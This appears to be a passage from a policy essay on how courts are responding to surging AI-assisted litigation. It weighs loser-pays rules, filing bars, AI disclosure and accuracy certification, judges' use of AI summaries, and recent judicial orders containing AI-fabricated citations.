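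A loser-pays rule charges a party roughly in proportion to the work it causes. In July 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld an award of more than $65,000 in fees and costs against a self-represented woman in a suit against an attorney over a failed property sale. Mealey's *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award* (2026) reports that the judges found her brief full of "nonsense" arguments and ordered her to explain why they should not also bar her from filing without a lawyer. Canadian Lawyer reports that a judge in British Columbia ordered plaintiffs who had cited invented cases to pay costs but let them pursue a reduced version of their property claims.

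If each side pays its own lawyers, the sales manager's claim nets her $60,000 on average. If the loser pays for both sides, the average falls to $32,000, and she has a 60 percent chance of losing and owing $80,000. A person with a house might reasonably give up a good claim rather than take that risk. A person with no savings risks much less, because the company could not collect. Loser-pays rules therefore deter cautious people more than they deter persistent litigants with nothing to lose.

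### Early screening

When a federal court waives the filing fee, a statute requires it to dismiss the case if the judge finds the claim frivolous or legally insufficient. Judges usually check this before the defendant has to respond, which saves the defendant money but doesn't save the judge time. If the plaintiff pays the $405 fee, the same complaint will often go unscreened until the defendant moves to dismiss. Screening therefore falls mainly on poor people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver has also fallen, so screening reaches a smaller share of their cases.

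ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017. A judge who dismissed every such case on sight would usually be right, but would also dismiss every good claim among them. More people gain from suing than the loss rate suggests, because some cases settle, and plaintiffs who settle usually get something.

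### Orders that bar a person from filing

Courts can also restrict one person's filings. On November 18, 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal ordered the clerk to reject any further filings from Willie Joe Jones unless a lawyer in good standing signs them. Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction, had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. The judges called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice" (quoted in Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*).

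Seventy documents in 19 months is about 22 every 180 days, nearly as many as both sides and the court together add to the docket in the first 180 days of an average self-represented federal case. Jones's legal training and record of dishonesty make him an easy case for a filing bar.

Florida courts have used the same order against people without his background. RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* describes an earlier case in which the Third District dismissed a man's appeals because he had misused AI, and barred him from filing again in the related probate cases unless a lawyer reviewed and signed the papers. Law360's *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* describes a case in which the court rejected a litigant's argument under the Americans with Disabilities Act and barred him from filing because his AI-generated papers contained false citations. The false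 citations justified a penalty, but some people with disabilities can hardly write a legal paper without AI tools.

An order requiring a lawyer's signature on a person's filings screens out bad papers without taking the court's time, because the lawyer has to read each paper and risks a penalty for signing a bad one. But a person who cannot pay a lawyer, or cannot find one willing to sign, cannot continue the case. A milder order requires the person to ask the judge's permission before each filing, which lets a good claim get through without a lawyer. The judge still has to read the requests but can limit them to a page.

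Courts have to give people a chance to object before barring them from filing. Another Florida District Court of Appeal, in *Jones v. State* (2017), reversed a bar against a different man named Jones because the trial judge had given him no notice and no reasonable opportunity to respond. The Florida Supreme Court gave notice and a chance to respond in 2026 to a man named Arce, who kept filing papers about closed family cases. It ordered him to justify himself and barred him when he failed to. This protection adds to what courts must read. When the Fourth District asked a family lawyer to explain her long filings, she sent 82 more pages.

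Some litigants argue that orders that restrict filings are unconstitutional. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Polo (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether a state court may enforce a filing restriction against a poor person who has no lawyer. The Court takes very few such petitions.

### Disclosure and certification

Since 2023 some federal judges have required lawyers to disclose whether they used AI. Shah and Levy write, without giving a source, that most district courts now require this. Florida's new rule instead requires a certificate that the citations are accurate. Sookman (2026) writes in *Here is a speech I prepared for the JusticeNet Advisory Board Meeting* that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal forbids parties to submit nonexistent cases or fabricated evidence, including material made by AI.

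The US federal courts look unlikely to adopt national rules on AI soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that officials were close to shelving the effort, partly because they could not agree how to define AI. A rule requiring disclosure of AI use has the same definition problem, since ordinary research databases and word processors now include AI features.

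Disclosing AI use adds a statement to each paper without reducing what a judge reads. A certificate of accuracy gives the signer some reason to cite less, because each citation needs checking, although software is making the checks easy. Disclosure mostly hurts honest self-represented people, because a judge who knows that a chatbot wrote the complaint may read it with more suspicion. Accuracy rules like those in Florida and British Columbia avoid this problem because they require the paper to be accurate but don't require people to say how they wrote it.

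### Magistrate judges and simplified tribunals

The federal judiciary can add magistrate judges, within its budget, without Congress creating new judgeships. A magistrate judge can decide an entire civil case if both sides agree. Otherwise, the magistrate judge can only recommend a ruling on a motion that would end the case, and if a party objects, the district judge must decide the disputed parts anew. AI makes objections easier to write, so sending more cases to magistrate judges could lead to two judges reading the same dispute.

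A simplified tribunal can deal with fake citations in far less time than a hearing on sanctions takes. British Columbia's online tribunal handles small claims and condominium disputes, mostly between people without lawyers. In *Blanes v. Stellers Jay Academy* (2026), a self-represented person cited cases that did not exist. Sookman reports that the tribunal gave no weight to the arguments based on them and noted its rule against such material.

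Simplified tribunals are faster but have weaker procedures. They usually allow little or no discovery, which suits a dispute over a deposit but would not suit the sales manager, whose evidence is in the company's email.

### Whether judges may use AI

Shah and Levy argue that judicial capacity is fixed partly because federal policy prohibits judges from using AI to draft opinions. They attribute the ban to interim guidance that the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, issued in 2024. But in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) says that an AI task force issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025, to allow "the use of and experimentation with AI tools" while protecting the integrity of the courts.

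The task force cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that they check all AI output independently, use "extreme caution" on novel legal questions, and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. It also encourages each court to consider defining which tasks staff may do with approved tools. These recommendations don't forbid judges from having AI draft opinions that they then check.

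The judiciary has not published the guidance, so the letter is the best available evidence of its contents. The task force's chair, Judge Sidney Thomas, described the guidance in similar terms in September 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). An individual court may still have a stricter policy.

Having to check all of AI's output limits the time savings more than any ban does, because AI saves a judge time only when checking is quicker than doing the work. Thomas gave examples where it is. At the federal appeals court for the western states, where people without lawyers filed 49 percent of appeals last year, AI turns handwritten papers into readable text. That court and two others also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural rules. Judge Alan Albright of Texas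 sees a similar use in organising materials before hearings and opinions (Albright, in *Judges On AI*).

Summaries are harder to check, because the only complete check on a summary of a sixty-page brief is to read the brief. But judges have long relied on law clerks' memos without rereading everything the clerks read, so a more reasonable standard is that an AI summary be at least as good as a clerk's. A court could test this by having a clerk and a model summarise the same briefs, then asking the lawyers on both sides to mark what each summary left out, without knowing who or what wrote it. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try out the best models. Evidence from working courts is limited. Curl and colleagues cite one early report that AI is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster, but that does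 not show that the decisions are as good.

A court could also show the AI summary to both parties and give each of them one page to correct it. This fits the adversarial system, because the party that made an argument is the most likely to notice that it is missing. It would also help catch a party that had written its brief to mislead the summariser, for example by repeating a doubtful claim until the summary presented it as agreed.

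### Errors in judges' own orders

Grassley wrote to the judiciary because of two rulings from the summer of 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* identifies the judges as Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi. Neals had withdrawn an opinion in a securities case and said that an intern had used ChatGPT against his chambers' policy.

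Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, quoted four phrases that were not in the law, and cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record. Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which his chambers put on the docket by mistake before the usual review.

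The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days after Wingate issued the order. He replaced it with a backdated version and called the mistakes "clerical", but the new version still cited a case that does not exist. On October 22, 2026, the federal appeals court in New Orleans cancelled the later injunction in the case and ordered the district to assign a different judge, but it did not sanction Wingate.

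In this case, a state government's legal team read the order closely and had the means to appeal. A self-represented person who loses because of an invented fact may not realise the judge's order is wrong or have anyone to ask. If courts used AI to save time on self-represented cases, they would be using it where the losing side is least able to catch mistakes.

### Proposals for changing how courts decide cases

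Curl and colleagues start with powers that judges already have. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint a neutral expert, paid by both sides, instead of reading reports from rival experts. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53, a judge can appoint a special master, an outsider who supervises part of a case and could settle a fight over AI document review that would otherwise produce a series of motions. Both measures cost the parties money, so they suit large cases better than a claim like the sales manager's, unless the judge makes the company pay most of the bill.

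Curl and colleagues also discuss AI arbitration as a voluntary alternative to court. A person facing an automated debt collection suit might prefer a quick AI decision to waiting years for a judge, and researchers could compare the results with those of human judges. But companies often impose arbitration through contracts that customers and employees cannot negotiate, and scholars disagree about whether federal arbitration law permits an AI arbitrator at all. Curl and colleagues oppose replacing judges with AI in the courts. They think the Constitution probably requires human judges, and that a court should choose its AI tools carefully instead of adopting them to keep up with the parties.

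One direct proposal is to appoint more judges. Its proponents think this is more achievable than Arbel does, and suggest earmarking money from taxes on legal services or on investors who fund lawsuits. They also mention letting lawyers pay to get out of a requirement to do free work. But Arbel estimates that courts would need to double their capacity to handle the extra cases, and Congress has rarely added judges in large numbers.

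Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use more AI, sending more simple cases to magistrate judges or special procedures, and possibly creating a new lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. Since the judiciary's guidance already permits AI use, the first idea needs reliable tools more than a policy change. A new AI-based court would probably have to let people appeal to a human judge. It would save time only if most people accepted the first decision, but AI makes appeals easy to write. Its users would also be mostly people without lawyers, while companies in larger cases would still have human judges.

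Arbel objects to rationing on similar grounds. Curl and colleagues report his warning that courts would sacrifice poorer people's access to justice to protect their own time if they made it harder to sue or banned AI. The objection is strong against high fees, loser-pays rules and orders requiring a lawyer's signature, because getting past them depends on wealth. It is weaker against length and motion limits that apply equally to everyone. Unlimited filing also harms people with good claims, who wait longer while judges read the dozens of papers another litigant has filed.

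Limits aimed at self-represented people would also miss most of the growth in docket entries, which comes from cases run by lawyers. A cap on motions that parties could exceed only with the court's permission would apply to those cases without making anyone hire a lawyer. Some of the other new cases, such as the immigration suits in Vermont, would be unnecessary if the government decided applications on time.
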